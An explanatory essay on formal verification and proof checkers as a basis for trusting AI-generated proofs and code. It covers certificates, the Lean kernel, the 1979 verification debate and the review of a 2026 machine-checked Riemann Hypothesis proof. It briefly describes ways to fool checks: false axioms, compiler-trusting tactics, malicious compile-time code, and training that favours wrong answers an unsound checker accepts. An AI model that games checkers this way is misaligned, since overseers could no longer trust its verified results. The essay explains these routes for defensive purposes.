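# Formal verification and reproducible correctness as a model for reliable AI, and where the model fails for natural language

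## What it means for an error to have a clear criterion

Formal verification means proving, in steps that a machine checks, that a program does what an exact written specification requires. For decades only specialists did it. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) lists an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack among the large systems built with it, and guesses that only a few hundred people know how to write the proofs. Interest has grown since language models began to write proofs and code faster than anyone can read them. Some of that output is wrong, and a mechanical check could catch the errors without a human reader. That works only where a rule settles what counts as an error, as it does most plainly in arithmetic.

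Anyone can check the claim that 8051 = 83 × 97 in a minute with a pencil, without knowing who found the factors or how. Finding them takes insight or labour. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school contest from around 1960 that gave him five minutes to factor 8051 without a pocket calculator. He could have tried every divisor up to about 90, the square root of 8051. Instead he spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick, returned to trial division too late and missed the problem. The trick was to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which factors into (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Pomerance points out that nobody even needs a theorem that the method works in general, because a claimed factor is so easy to test.

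At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in October 1903, Frank Nelson Cole walked to the board in silence, worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 in longhand and got the same number, according to Oxford University Press's blog (2015). *Hunting Prime Numbers* notes that the Society's *Bulletin* does not mention the standing ovation he is said to have received, and that a single later author is the only source for the claim that he spent three years on the calculation. These biographical details are doubtful, but the product is correct, and anyone with some patience can confirm it.

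Suppose the request is "summarize this report fairly". Two careful readers can disagree about whether a summary gave a minority view too much room, and no calculation can settle the disagreement. A program can check parts of the task, such as the word count or whether every figure in the summary also appears in the report. But a summary can pass both checks and still be slanted, because "fairly" is vague and depends on who is reading and why.

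### Certificates and checkers

A criterion of error is a rule that determines whether an output is wrong without relying on anyone's opinion. A checker is a program that applies such a rule and accepts or rejects the output. A certificate is extra material supplied with an answer to make it easy to check. For example, if the question is whether 8051 is composite, the answer is "yes" and the factors 83 and 97 are the certificate.

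Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011) describe the general pattern in *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms*. A user feeds in x and receives an output y together with a certificate w. A checker accepts the triple (x, y, w) if and only if w proves that y = f(x), where f is the function the program is supposed to compute. In their tutorial example, the input is a graph, meaning a set of points with lines between some of them, and the program decides whether the points can be coloured with two colours so that the ends of every line differ. An ordinary program would return only "yes" or "no", but a certifying program also returns the colouring for a "yes" or a closed loop of odd length for a "no". Such a loop proves that two colours are not enough, because the colours must alternate around it and the last point would then have the same colour as the first.

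In the lecture slides *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn sets three conditions on a good certificate: a valid one exists exactly when the answer is right, the proof that a valid certificate implies a right answer is elementary, and checking whether a certificate is valid is trivial. In other slides with the same title, he observes that users need to understand only the checker, so the owner of a commercial program can keep the program itself secret.

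Negative answers are where certificates take more work. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, looks at solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions, and at the security analyses that rely on them. When a solver finds a solution, anyone can try it out. When it reports that none exists (no attack path, say), there is nothing to look at unless the solver also writes out a proof. Philipp gives a miniature one. Let x and y each be true or false, and require all four of these:

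1. x or y
2. x or not-y
3. not-x or y
4. not-x or not-y

Suppose x is false. Condition 1 forces y to be true, which breaks condition 2, so x must be true. But then condition 3 forces y to be true, which breaks condition 4, so no assignment works. The certificate lists these two steps and, in order, the conditions each one uses, so the checker can verify them without searching.

A checker is sound if it never accepts something wrong, and complete if it never rejects something right. Philipp's design requires soundness but not completeness. Rejecting a correct certificate, he writes, "costs coverage, never soundness", and a verdict of "not certified" carries no claim. This is the sensible choice when the generator is poor. If a generator is right once in 100 attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones, then 10,000 attempts produce 100 accepted right answers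 and 99 accepted wrong ones, so nearly half of what the user receives is wrong. With a sound checker, 99 attempts in 100 are still wasted, but no wrong answer reaches the user. An unsound checker may do worse in practice than these figures suggest, because any training process that rewards acceptance will favour the wrong answers that pass.

### Specifications, tests and proofs

A certificate shows that one answer is correct, while formal verification proves that a program meets its specification on every permitted input. The specification states in a formal language exactly what the program must guarantee, and a computer checks the proof.

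*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay from the team behind the programming language Lean, reports that the language model Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. Lean is also a proof assistant, a tool for writing and checking proofs, and Claude used it to prove that compressing and then decompressing any input under about a billion bytes returns the original data at every compression level.

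Testing would have established less than the proof. A tester runs the program on inputs whose correct outputs are already known, but Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* notes that such outputs are often hard to find, since nobody would need the program if they were easy to find. The round-trip property removes this difficulty because the correct output is the input. Even so, a single kilobyte of data can take 2⁸¹⁹² different values, a number with more than two thousand digits, and a test suite samples only a handful of them, while the proof covers them all. Certificates narrow the gap between the two methods, as Alkassar and colleagues remark, because a checker makes every run of the program a test as well.

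The proof, however, covers only the specification as written. Engineers separate verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is the right one. A "compressor" that returns its input unchanged, paired with a decompressor that does the same, satisfies the round-trip property in the zlib theorem but saves no space. (The Lean version also passed the library's existing tests, which a do-nothing compressor would presumably fail.) *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. It traces a defect in the software's encoder for FrodoKEM, a key-exchange scheme, to a specification that did not match the published standard, and ranks this kind of mismatch as the largest remaining risk.

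Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes that the machine check the answer and the human check the question. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a very long proof and a very short statement, so a person who reads only the statement saves nearly all the work. Fermat is an easier case than a medical device or a voting system, whose specification, the Lean team's essay concedes, "encodes values, not just logic". Two reviewers may read such a specification closely and remain as divided as before.

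Correctness also differs from reproducibility. An output is reproducible if the same input, program and settings produce it again. In 1991 the developers of LEDA, a library of algorithms, added a program that decides whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn with no lines crossing. Alkassar and colleagues recount that in 1993 a researcher sent in a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. Rerunning a deterministic program on that graph would only have repeated the mistake. The drawing exposed the mistake because it was a certificate that the graph was planar. An output can also be correct without being reproducible. A randomised search for a factor of 8051 might return 83 on one run and 97 on the next, and both answers are correct. A language model that produces the same summary on every run is reproducible, but that doesn't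 make the summary fair.

### The argument in five premises

The case for building reliable AI on this model is easy to find in brief. Kleppmann writes that it does not matter if language models hallucinate nonsense when they write proofs, because the proof checker will reject any invalid one. The Lean team's essay puts the AI outside the "trust boundary", with only a small checking program inside it. Galois' *AI + formal methods* offers the same pairing to customers in medicine, finance and defence. (Galois sells such work and the Lean team has a platform to promote, so their confidence is no evidence that the argument succeeds.) These versions leave most of their assumptions unstated. Written out, the argument needs five:

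1. The output can take a form for which an exact definition of correctness exists.
2. That definition says what people meant.
3. A program can check whether an output meets it.
4. That program, and everything it rests on, deserves trust.
5. Anyone can repeat the check and get the same verdict.

If all five hold, the check catches errors whatever produced the output, and people can safely use an unreliable generator for that purpose.

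Suppose the checker accepts an output. The output then meets the definition, because the checker works correctly (premises 3 and 4), and it is right in the sense people cared about, because the definition matches the intention (premise 2). A sceptic can confirm this without taking anyone's word for it, because the check is repeatable (premise 5). This argument doesn't depend on how the generator works, how its developer trained it or whether its stated reasoning is honest. The generator's quality affects only how often an output passes, so a generator that never produces an acceptable answer is safe but useless. "Safely" here covers only the harm from relying on a wrong answer, not whatever an AI agent does to files and networks while it works on one.

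Premise 1 requires an output such as a number, a proof or a program, or something that people can turn into one. A factorization qualifies as it stands. A fair summary would qualify only after someone restated "fair" as a rule or translated the summary into a formal language.

Checking that a formal definition matches what people meant is a form of validation, and no checker can do it alone, because the intended meaning exists only in people's heads or in ordinary prose. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists some ways a formal statement can fail to match: a definition differs from the intended one, an assumption is missing, or the conditions are impossible to meet. In the last case, the statement is true only because nothing meets its conditions, as with "Every even number that is also odd is greater than a million." In one public case, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes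 problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026 as a paper with a machine-checked Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team under Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

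A claim can have an exact meaning even if no program can always check it. For example, "This program will run forever" is exact, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide it for every program. With a certificate, the checker only has to determine whether the attached proof is valid, rather than whether the claim is true. However, the generator must supply that proof, and some true claims have no proof.

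Trusting a checker means trusting its whole trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the result to hold. For his own system, Philipp includes the core of the proof assistant, compilers, the parsers that read input files, the code that prints the verdict and the human review of specifications. Small size helps but doesn't guarantee that a checker is correct. Alkassar and colleagues discuss a checker, short enough to print on a page, for the problem of pairing off as many clients of a dating service as possible. The version in the LEDA developers' book doesn't test whether a client appears in two pairs, so it could accept an invalid list. Alkassar and colleagues' remedy is to verify the checker formally, which is feasible because it is much simpler than the program it checks.

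When anyone can repeat the check, people who did not produce a result can still rely on it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude's help. The proof was roughly 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community and the maintainers of its mathematical library ran it through several independent checkers and certified it about a day later. Lean (2026) lists such checkers in C++, in Rust and in Lean itself, and invites anyone to build another. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one checker is unlikely to be present in the others. By contrast,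 when OpenAI announced a result in October about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics beneath particle physics, it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times, so outside mathematicians had nothing to check.

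## How a proof checker decides that a proof is correct

The programs that accepted the Riemann proof apply a fixed set of logical rules to one step after another. They contain no number theory and would check a proof about card games in the same way. Every major proof assistant, including Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, has a program like this at its centre, called the kernel, which decides whether a proof is valid. A much larger body of software around the kernel helps people write definitions, statements and proofs in the assistant's formal language.

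In *Verified Collaboration*, De Moura (2025) compares working in Lean, which he created, to playing a computer game. The screen shows what the user still has to prove. A move, called a tactic, is a small program that simplifies this goal, splits it into easier goals or proves it. An AI model can choose the moves instead of a person, or write an entire proof without this step-by-step interaction.

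Nobody needs to trust the tactics or the model. Rocq's manual explains that tactics build a proof term, a complete proof written as a single expression in a small core language. The kernel then checks the term, so a faulty tactic can't get an invalid proof accepted. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, ammkrn's guide for people who want to write their own checkers, gives the unusual example of Aesop, a tool that searches for Lean proofs automatically. Part of Aesop relies on a definition that breaks the rules of Lean's logic, which the kernel would reject in a proof. But Aesop needs the definition only during the search, and the kernel still checks any proof Aesop finds.

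### A worked example

Take the statement "if p and q, then q and p", where p and q stand for any two propositions. In Lean, one line both states and proves it:

`theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := fun h ↦ ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

The symbol ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". Everything after `:=` is the proof term.

Lean and Rocq treat a proposition as a type, the programmer's term for a kind of data, such as whole numbers or text. A proof of the proposition is a piece of data of that type. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) describes this analogy, known as the Curry–Howard correspondence. Theorems correspond to types, proofs to programs, and proof checking to type checking, the routine test that stops a programmer from adding a number to a name. A proof of "p and q" is a pair that holds a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of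 "if p, then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q.

`fun h ↦ ⟨h.2, h.1⟩` is a function that takes a pair `h` and returns a new pair with the two members swapped.

Before the kernel sees the term, a part of Lean called the elaborator fills in what the user left out, namely that h is a proof of p ∧ q and that the new pair should prove q ∧ p. The kernel then computes the type of the whole term from the inside outwards:

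1. The input h has type p ∧ q.
2. The second member of h, written h.2, therefore has type q.
3. The first member, h.1, has type p.
4. A pair whose members have types q and p, in that order, has type q ∧ p.
5. A function from p ∧ q to q ∧ p has type p ∧ q → q ∧ p.

Finally, the kernel compares this type with the statement. They match, so it accepts the theorem and stores it under the name `swap` so that later proofs can cite it. The kernel counts two expressions as equal if they are written identically or if calculation turns one into the other, as with 2 + 2 and 4.

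The faulty term `fun h ↦ ⟨h.1, h.2⟩` leaves the pair in its original order. Normally the elaborator reports an error before the term reaches the kernel, because the first member should be a proof of q but is a proof of p. But the elaborator is a large program that may have bugs. If it let the term through, the kernel would still reject it, at a point that depends on the type the elaborator gave the new pair. If that type is q ∧ p, the kernel stops at step 4, because the first member should have type q but has type p. If it is p ∧ q, all five steps succeed and the kernel arrives at p ∧ q → p ∧ q. The kernel then rejects the term when it compares this result with the theorem's statement, p ∧ q → q ∧ p, because p and q are different variables and no calculation turns one into the other.

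With that second label, the faulty term is a valid proof of "if p and q, then p and q". It fails only as a proof of the statement the user attached to it.

### Stored proofs and protected theorems

According to *A Nice and Accurate Checker for the Mathematical Language Automath*, the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed Automath, a language for detailed proofs, around 1967. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion, named after him, if a small, independent program can check the proofs that the assistant produces. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, writes that the main attraction is that someone who completely distrusts the supplier of a proof can write their own checker, and then has to trust only that checker and the logic itself.

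Lean and Rocq follow this design. The proof term is a certificate, and Lean can export it to a file for other software to check. ammkrn estimates that writing a checker takes more than an afternoon but is within an amateur's reach. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a checker of the same name as the first complete one for the current version of Lean apart from the original. The checker can recheck all of Lean's mathematical library and runs 20% to 50% slower than the original.

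In 1972, the British computer scientist Robin Milner was working on a proof assistant called Stanford LCF, and the space needed to store proofs was a serious obstacle. Dozens of researchers shared the machine he used, which could address little more than a megabyte of memory. For the system's successor, Edinburgh LCF, he decided to carry out the steps of a proof without recording them and to keep only the theorem. But a system that doesn't store its proofs needs another way to tell a real theorem from a formula that somebody has just labelled as one.

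Milner made "theorem" a protected data type. The programming language lets only a few functions create values of this type, one for each axiom or rule of inference. A tactic can be long and complicated, but it can obtain theorems only by calling those functions.

This design proves the same example with five functions. The notation A ⊢ B means "B follows from A". The first function can take any formula as an assumption, and given p ∧ q it returns p ∧ q ⊢ p ∧ q. Two more extract the halves, p ∧ q ⊢ q and p ∧ q ⊢ p. A fourth joins them into p ∧ q ⊢ q ∧ p, and the last moves the assumption into the statement, which gives ⊢ p ∧ q → q ∧ p. A user who joins the halves in the wrong order gets ⊢ p ∧ q → p ∧ q, which is true but not what they wanted. The functions never build an invalid proof, so there is none to reject.

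Milner's design leaves nothing for an outsider to recheck, so, as Paulson says, a sceptic has to trust the kernel. This favours de Bruijn's design for proofs from AI companies, because outsiders will want to recheck them. Isabelle follows Milner's design but can also write out proof terms for a separate checker.

### Why finding a proof is harder than checking one

In the example, the form of the term determined which rule the kernel applied at each point, and the check ended when the kernel reached the end of the term. But even a short term can require an enormous calculation. If the kernel runs out of time or memory, it doesn't accept the proof, which reduces completeness but doesn't affect soundness.

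Finding a proof requires constant choices about which theorem to cite, which case to split, and which intermediate claim to try. In ordinary logic, a statement as simple as the one above can be settled mechanically by trying every combination of true and false for its letters. Two letters allow only four combinations, but a hundred allow about 10³⁰, and no table can cover every case of a statement about all numbers or all sets.

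To search for a proof of a statement, a machine could list every possible proof in order of length and check each one. If the statement has a proof, the machine will eventually reach it. If it has none, the machine will run forever, and an observer cannot tell whether no proof exists or the machine has not reached it yet. Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement in first-order logic (the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists"), whether it has a proof.

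Church's result also explains why some short statements have extremely long proofs. No computable formula can turn the length of a provable statement into a limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one existed, a machine could try every proof up to the limit and, if none worked, report that the statement has no proof. Church showed that no machine can decide this for every statement. Asperti and colleagues use this gap between the lengths of statements and proofs to argue against people who expect every important theorem to have an elegant proof. They see no reason to think that interesting theorems have shorter proofs than other theorems.

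Any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic and has machine-checkable proofs leaves some statement about numbers with neither a proof nor a disproof. Kurt Gödel proved a version of this theorem in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser later strengthened it to this form. Some truths therefore have no proof in Lean, however good the AI searching for one. Extra axioms settle some of these cases and leave others open. Gödel also showed that no such system can prove its own consistency. Carneiro's proof in Lean that parts of a Lean kernel are correct, for example, doesn't show that Lean's rules can never lead to a contradiction.

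None of this makes it harder to check a proof that someone has already found. It also gives humans no obvious advantage over machines, since a mathematician who works from the same axioms faces the same gaps, and it doesn't show that any particular open problem is unsolvable. Church proved that no method can always answer, which is compatible with a method that usually answers on the problems people care about. Programmers have been building such methods for decades. As *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003) remarks, they can always add features to a prover until it handles the theorems they want, but the resulting software is hard to trust. That was a good reason to keep the kernel small long before anyone used a language model to search for proofs.

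### The objection of 1979

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that machine-checked proofs of software would never convince anybody. They begin with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician explains a proof to a colleague at a blackboard and, if it seems plausible and interesting, writes it up and sends it to referees. Once it is published, readers restate it in their own terms, generalize it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. After enough of this, the community regards the theorem as established, though formal logic has played almost no part in the process.

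Mathematicians also find errors this way, they argue. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years until Percy Heawood found the flaw. Later, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same object in topology. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group's proof agreed with the Americans. This example seems to hurt the argument at least as much as it helps, because two highly motivated teams read closely and still missed the kind of error that a proof checker is best at finding.

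"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" objects to program verification because nobody will ever read the proofs. In its example, a programmer feeds 300 lines of code to a verifier and returns to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". The paper argues that without readers, such a proof cannot gain credibility gradually, so people can only believe it blindly or not at all. It also predicted that the message would never appear for any real program, but the verified compilers and operating-system kernels of later decades have refuted that prediction.

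*Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Communications of the ACM, 1979) printed readers' letters about the paper by De Millo and colleagues. Several readers were delighted, but Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at SRI International, objected that a theorem either follows from the axioms or it doesn't, and that its correctness is not a matter for "a general election". W. D. Maurer, who worked on verification, compared a verifier to a compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions. Nobody reads those instructions either, because people trust the compiler. De Millo and colleagues had scoffed that nobody runs into the hall to announce a verification, and Maurer replied that he had once turned back from the highway to tell a colleague why a sorting program must stop. They had also cited *Principia Mathematica*, Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, as evidence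 that formal proof is hopeless in practice. Maurer calculated that a computer running a million instructions a second could check its 1,907 pages in under two hours.

For a while, the critics seemed to be right in practice. Tony Hoare had described a vision of provably correct software in 1969, but by 1995, according to Communications of the ACM, he was writing that the world did not suffer much from the problems his research was meant to solve. McCarthy (1985), however, held that being verifiable by a computer is part of what makes something a proof.

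Asperti and colleagues returned to the dispute thirty years later with better evidence. De Millo and colleagues had cited an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take two thousand pages, and almost inconceivably more from first principles. But a checker needs to check a lemma only once. Later proofs can cite it by name instead of starting again from first principles. Asperti and colleagues also recount the review of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the usual pyramid of oranges. The proof relied on a great deal of computation, and after three years the reviewers for the *Annals of Mathematics* believed that it was correct but could not check it thoroughly. Hales then turned to proof assistants to verify it.

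The Riemann proof makes the position of 1979 harder still to hold, since mathematicians accepted it within days although no one can read it. Yet people did not stop relying on one another. De Millo and colleagues count use and reuse among the things that make a theorem believable, and a kernel gets plenty of both. Lean's developers put its mathematical library at more than 270,000 theorems by over 750 contributors. The social process has largely moved from the single proof to the checker and the shared definitions, which people do read, reuse and reimplement. For the question of whether each step follows from the last, that is probably a better arrangement than the old one. (Kernels have had bugs all the same.)

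Proof checking works less well for errors in the statement itself. Paulson argues for proofs that people can read, partly because a legible proof can expose a wrong definition when its steps depart from the expected reasoning. A reader who sees a supposedly deep theorem proved in two lines will suspect that the theorem is weaker than its title suggests. This warning is lost if nobody reads the proof. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, looks back on the paper he had co-written and asks who proves that the specification is correct. This is the problem of validation, and Maurer had already conceded in 1979 that there is no way to prove what users want.

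### Knowing that a theorem holds and knowing why

De Millo and colleagues quote the mathematician Yuri Manin's remark that a good proof makes us wiser, but a kernel does not test whether a proof does this. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University makes a similar point in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, where he notes that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, a correct theorem that interests no one.

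Lipton illustrates the difference with two results about packing spheres. Hales used formal methods to remove the last doubts about his result for three dimensions. Maryna Viazovska's solution for eight dimensions did not need them. Other mathematicians understood it within days, and within a week she and four colleagues were adapting it to prove the corresponding result in 24 dimensions. They could do this because her proof showed why her theorem was true, while Hales's formal proof established only that his theorem was true.

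Asperti and colleagues take up a suggestion by Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of science, that computers may separate two jobs that proofs have done together since Euclid. The machine would certify that a statement is true, and mathematicians would look for an explanation. One commenter on Lipton's post doubted that the jobs could be separated, arguing that nobody can formalize a proof without first understanding it thoroughly.

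That was a fair point about human formalizers in 2019, but a partial counterexample soon appeared. In November 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a theorem of his that still left him with "some small lingering doubts". A team under Johan Commelin had verified the crucial lemma by May 2021 and the whole theorem by July 2022. De Moura reports that they also simplified the proof, although they did not understand all of it and Commelin could see only about two steps ahead. Scholze said that he had been unable to keep all the objects of the proof in his head, and that Lean had helped in finding a way through it. So a formal proof can help people understand an argument, at least when they build it themselves, piece by piece.

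AI may generate a proof without anyone having done that work. For many purposes this hardly matters. An engineer who wants to know whether a compression library loses data doesn't need an elegant explanation. But a mathematician who wants to adapt the Riemann proof to a related conjecture needs the idea behind it, and will have to extract that idea from the Lean code or find it some other way.

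## What a machine-checked proof still takes on trust

Anyone who builds on the Riemann proof also relies on its trusted base. For a proof in Lean, that base consists of the statement it proves, the definitions in that statement, the axioms, the kernel, the compiler used to build the kernel, and the hardware. The Riemann proof is a good test of how well people can check each part, because nobody could read the whole proof instead.

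Levent Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 with a four-page note in place of a paper. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, split across 14 compressed archives. The code isn't tidy. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," Alpöge wrote, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. (He also explained that a widely reported figure of 250,000 pages had been a joke.)

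In a joint statement of 21 November, the Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, describe four checks. As menow.fr lists them, they are that the code states the right problem, that it compiles, that the theorem it proves is the expected one, and that the proof is valid. The kernel checks only whether the proof is valid, so the other three needed separate work. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his own checks.

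### The statement and its definitions

The zeta function takes a complex number s and returns another. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann Hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Mathlib's version also excludes s = 1, because the value Mathlib assigns there is arbitrary. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return something for every input.

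The Riemann Hypothesis takes only a line or two to state in Lean, because the difficult part is in the definition of zeta. Textbooks introduce the function as the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which works only when the real part of s is greater than 1. The zeros that the hypothesis concerns all have real parts between 0 and 1, so a correct definition has to extend the function to where the sum doesn't converge. If someone forgot this and defined zeta as the sum alone, Mathlib would give it the value 0 wherever the sum doesn't converge. Every number with real part 3/4 would then be a zero, and the kernel would accept a short, valid disproof of the "Riemann Hypothesis" that had nothing to do with prime numbers.

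Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how the theory of these functions was added to Mathlib, along with a formal statement of the hypothesis. They also proved Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. A badly wrong definition would probably have blocked that proof. They published the statement the year before Alpöge's announcement, so neither he nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit their argument.

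Members of the Lean community have found worse problems in other projects. One project contained a theorem named RH, which a reviewer pointed out was mathematically trivial and didn't apply to the zeta function. It relied on a symmetry between s and 1 − s that zeta lacks, since zeta is 0 at −2 but about 1.202 at 3. In January 2026, reviewers looked at a repository about the existence of smooth solutions to equations (Lean community, 2026). Its definition of a solution put no condition on the domain, the set of points where the solution has to work, so a user could choose the empty set and automatically meet any requirement on its points. The author had also given some quantities default values without realizing that users could replace them. None of these flaws would make a kernel reject a proof.

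unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that reviewers of the Riemann proof used two independent comparison tools to confirm that its theorem was exactly Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`. A person reading the code could miss a changed statement, because a Lean project can redefine symbols so that the statement looks the same. The tools also matched the library's other main theorems, five in all, with their intended statements, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). Those theorems extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions closely related to zeta, but not to every function for which mathematicians have proposed a version of the hypothesis.

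Head Topics reports that Sutherland also checked whether the proof could be used to derive other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a useful test of the definitions because some equivalents don't mention zeta. Jeffrey Lagarias found one in 2002. For a whole number n, let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann Hypothesis is true exactly if, for every n, the divisors of n add up to at most H + eᴴ ln H. For n = 6, the divisors add up to 12 and the limit is about 12.8. Anyone with school mathematics can check that a Lean version of this statement has the right meaning, which is much harder for the zeta function.

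### The axioms

A Lean file can declare anything it likes as an axiom. Someone could declare the Riemann Hypothesis itself, cite it as the proof on the next line, and the kernel would accept the result. The defence is the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* names the three that Mathlib uses:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
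- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one member, Lean may pick one without a rule for finding it.
- `Quot.sound`: when Lean groups objects by some relation, related objects become equal, as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction.

The five main theorems in the Riemann library depend only on these, according to unwire.hk. Alpöge had claimed in his note, quoted by thezvi, that he and Claude formalized the arguments "without assumptions", and the command let outsiders confirm that. It would also have revealed any use of `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, which would be tedious to find by eye in 17 million lines.

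The list of axioms also shows whether a proof depends on the compiler. Usually the kernel does any calculation in a proof itself, which is slow. A tactic called `native_decide` instead has Lean compile the calculation into machine code, run it and accept the answer as proved. This is much faster, but a mistake in the compiler can then turn a false statement into a theorem. One short false "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on an extra axiom under which the compiler's results count as proved. The theorem is true, so its conclusion raised no suspicion, but the proof was suspiciously short, and the extra axiom showed where to look. Trusting compiled code is risky in practice, since work on the Lean version of zlib uncovered a bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use.

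The three standard axioms must still be taken on trust, because Lean can't prove its own consistency. But ordinary mathematics uses similar principles all the time, so a contradiction among them would affect far more than the Riemann proof.

### The kernel and the machines that run it

When Lean compiles a file, it passes each proof to the kernel, so a successful compilation already checks the logic. That isn't enough for code from a stranger, because Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation, and a malicious one could interfere with how Lean records theorems. The communities therefore also ran their checkers on what Mint (2026) calls an inert export, a copy of the finished proof with no code to execute.

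*The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) lists a parser, macro system, elaborator, tactic framework and build system among Lean's components. A checker that reads the export doesn't depend on any of these, but it does depend on the program that wrote the export having copied the theorem faithfully.

Sutherland updated his log at 16:10 UTC on 22 November, about two days after the release. These were the results by then, as Head Topics and *Гипотеза Римана* relay them:

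| Check | Result by 22 November |
|---|---|
| Compilation of all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| Comparison of the five main theorems with their intended statements | All matched |
| nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, on the full export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s |
| con-leche, another independent checker, on the full export | Accepted in 3 min 15 s |
| lean4lean, Carneiro's checker, module by module | Accepted all 175,187 |
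| Lean's own kernel on the full export | Still running |
| An end-to-end check | Still running |

Five modules failed in lean4lean because they reached its limit on computation steps, but passed once Sutherland raised the limit. A sound checker may therefore reject a valid proof if its step limit is too low.

The reports differ about Lean's own kernel. unwire.hk reports that every module passed a kernel replay, a second run of the kernel over the finished proofs, while *Гипотеза Римана* lists the kernel's run on the full export as unfinished. Both may be right, since replaying modules one at a time is different from checking the whole export at once. Either way, the joint statement came out before Sutherland had finished everything on his list. That seems defensible, because the kernel had already checked each module during compilation, and other programs had accepted the whole export by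 the time of the update.

Hardware is the smallest risk here. A stray memory fault can corrupt one run on one computer, but dozens of people have recompiled the library without finding an error, and the same fault is very unlikely to strike all of them in the same place. A design flaw, however, affects every chip of the same model. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processors got certain divisions wrong, and two Pentiums would have given the same wrong answer. Running the check on different kinds of processor helps catch such flaws.

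### Two checkers can fail together

Programmers can't rule out bugs in the kernel so easily. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq, with help from human experts. False is a proposition that should have no proof. Anything follows from it, so a person who can prove it can also prove the Riemann Hypothesis, and its negation, in one more line. The search shows that a capable model can find serious bugs in a mature proof assistant if someone asks it to look. It doesn't measure how often a kernel accepts an unintentional mistake in a proof, which is probably very rare.

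The usual reply is that independent checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* goes further, arguing that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs at once. They may all have bugs, as most software does, but an error in this proof would go undetected only if every checker had a bug that let it through.

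If two checkers each accept one in 1,000 invalid proofs and their failures are independent, both will accept only one in a million. A third such checker would reduce this to one in a billion.

But some proofs are harder to check than others. Suppose 1% of invalid proofs use an obscure feature of Lean's logic, and each of two checkers wrongly accepts a tenth of those but makes no other mistakes. Each checker still fails on one invalid proof in 1,000, but both fail on a tenth of a tenth of 1%, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates would suggest, even though the two programs share no code. Checkers also implement the same logic, often from the same documentation, and they may read the same export file.

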